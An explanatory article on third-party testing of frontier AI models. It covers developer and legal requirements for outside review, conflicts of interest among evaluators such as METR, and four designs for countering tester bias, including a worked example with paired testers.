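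Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that the company has judged to be past the AI research threshold and the public version also leaves out information a safety researcher would need. If the company's stake in the result biased it towards judging that a model had not crossed the threshold, that bias could also remove the requirement for an outside check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. So far Anthropic has done more than it requires of itself, since METR reviewed the research sections of both the February and August reports.

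### What the rules cover

Illinois has the strictest American law on outside testing. From 2028, large frontier developers there must undergo a yearly audit of catastrophic risks by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. The law does not appoint anyone to approve the auditors. From September 2026, California offers an official designation to testing organisations that can show expertise and independence, but developers do not have to use them.

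The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that could pose large-scale risks. A developer can do without them if the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if the developer searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) leaves developers more freedom, recommending outside assessments "where appropriate". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, favours a scale of four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if someone tries to deceive the auditors.

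Government institutes can test models without money from developers or donors. Nine countries and the EU belong to a network of these institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published guidance for outside testers in July. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) covers tests that a computer can score without a person judging each answer. But governments also have a stake in the results. A government may want its own AI industry to beat a foreign rival, or may want evidence of danger to support a law it has already proposed.

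Nearly all of these rules concern tests of existing models, not forecasts. The EU code does not require outside evaluators to check a developer's estimate of when its models will reach the next tier of risk. Anthropic's reviews are a partial exception, because the company can declare its AI research threshold met based on expectations alone, and a reviewer may then have to judge a forecast.

Independent testing can still improve forecasts by giving everyone better data. METR has measured the length of the software tasks that successive Claude models can complete, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Anyone can extend that trend and compare the result with the date a developer has forecast. A developer can publish a biased forecast, but others can question it using measurements the developer does not control.

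### Expertise against independence

Strict rules on conflicts of interest could exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it has worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff would have to withdraw from many assessments if they followed the rules for accountants. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

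METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, so these ties probably haven't silenced it. The ties could still influence which risks its staff look for and which of the company's assumptions seem too obvious to question. Hiring testers from outside this social circle would help, but many of them would need training to draw out a model's full abilities, and without it they could miss dangerous ones.

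Governments could reduce this problem by paying to train testers from other fields, though that would take years. In the meantime, an experienced tester with ties to the industry could work alongside an outsider who has fewer ties and less experience. Both would need the same access to the model, or the outsider would depend on the insider's account of what it did.

### Four designs compared

Developers and regulators could adopt any of four designs that guard against different sources of bias: disclosing stakes, pooling funding, assigning testers at random, and pairing testers with opposing stakes.

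| Design | Motivated reasoning | Strategic reporting | Selection effects | Choices made upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little effect | Makes misreporting easier to suspect | Lets readers see who did the testing | Helps only if testers also disclose unused tests |
| Pooled funding | Weakens the financial motive but not existing beliefs | Removes the fear of losing a client | Little effect | Helps if the fund also approves the tests |
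| Random assignment | Little effect | Removes the reward for leniency | Stops companies picking friendly testers | Little effect |
| Paired testers | Each looks for the other's mistakes | Each can expose the other | Balances two known leanings | Each can propose tests the other would leave out |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends that testers disclose conflicts of interest when they report results. But a reader who learns that a developer paid for a test doesn't know how far the payment changed the result, if at all. Pooled funding and random assignment of testers work better together, because a developer that can choose its tester can reward leniency with more work even when the money comes from a shared fund.

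Paired testers are the only one of the four designs that puts a biased tester's motive to use. Take the earlier example of a tester who would rather not find a crossing, and who reports "not crossed" for 98% of harmless models and 50% of dangerous ones. Pair this tester with one who would rather find a crossing, and who reports "crossed" for 98% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones. If 400 of 1,000 models are dangerous and the two make their mistakes independently, these are the results:

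| Reports | Number of models | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "not crossed" | 298 | 1% |
| Both say "crossed" | 202 | 97% |
| They disagree | 500 | 40% |

When the two testers agree, their result leaves much less doubt than a single neutral tester's, which left a 13% chance of a crossing after an all-clear and an 84% chance after an alarm. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the chance of a crossing is still the original 40%. Somebody then has to find out why they disagree, perhaps by having each repeat the other's tests. Courts often face the same problem when opposing forensic experts disagree.

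The two testers, one hoping to find danger and the other hoping not to, would also have to avoid sharing a blind spot, such as the same weak methods for eliciting a model's capabilities. The developer would have to give both the same access, which few developers would do unless a law required it.
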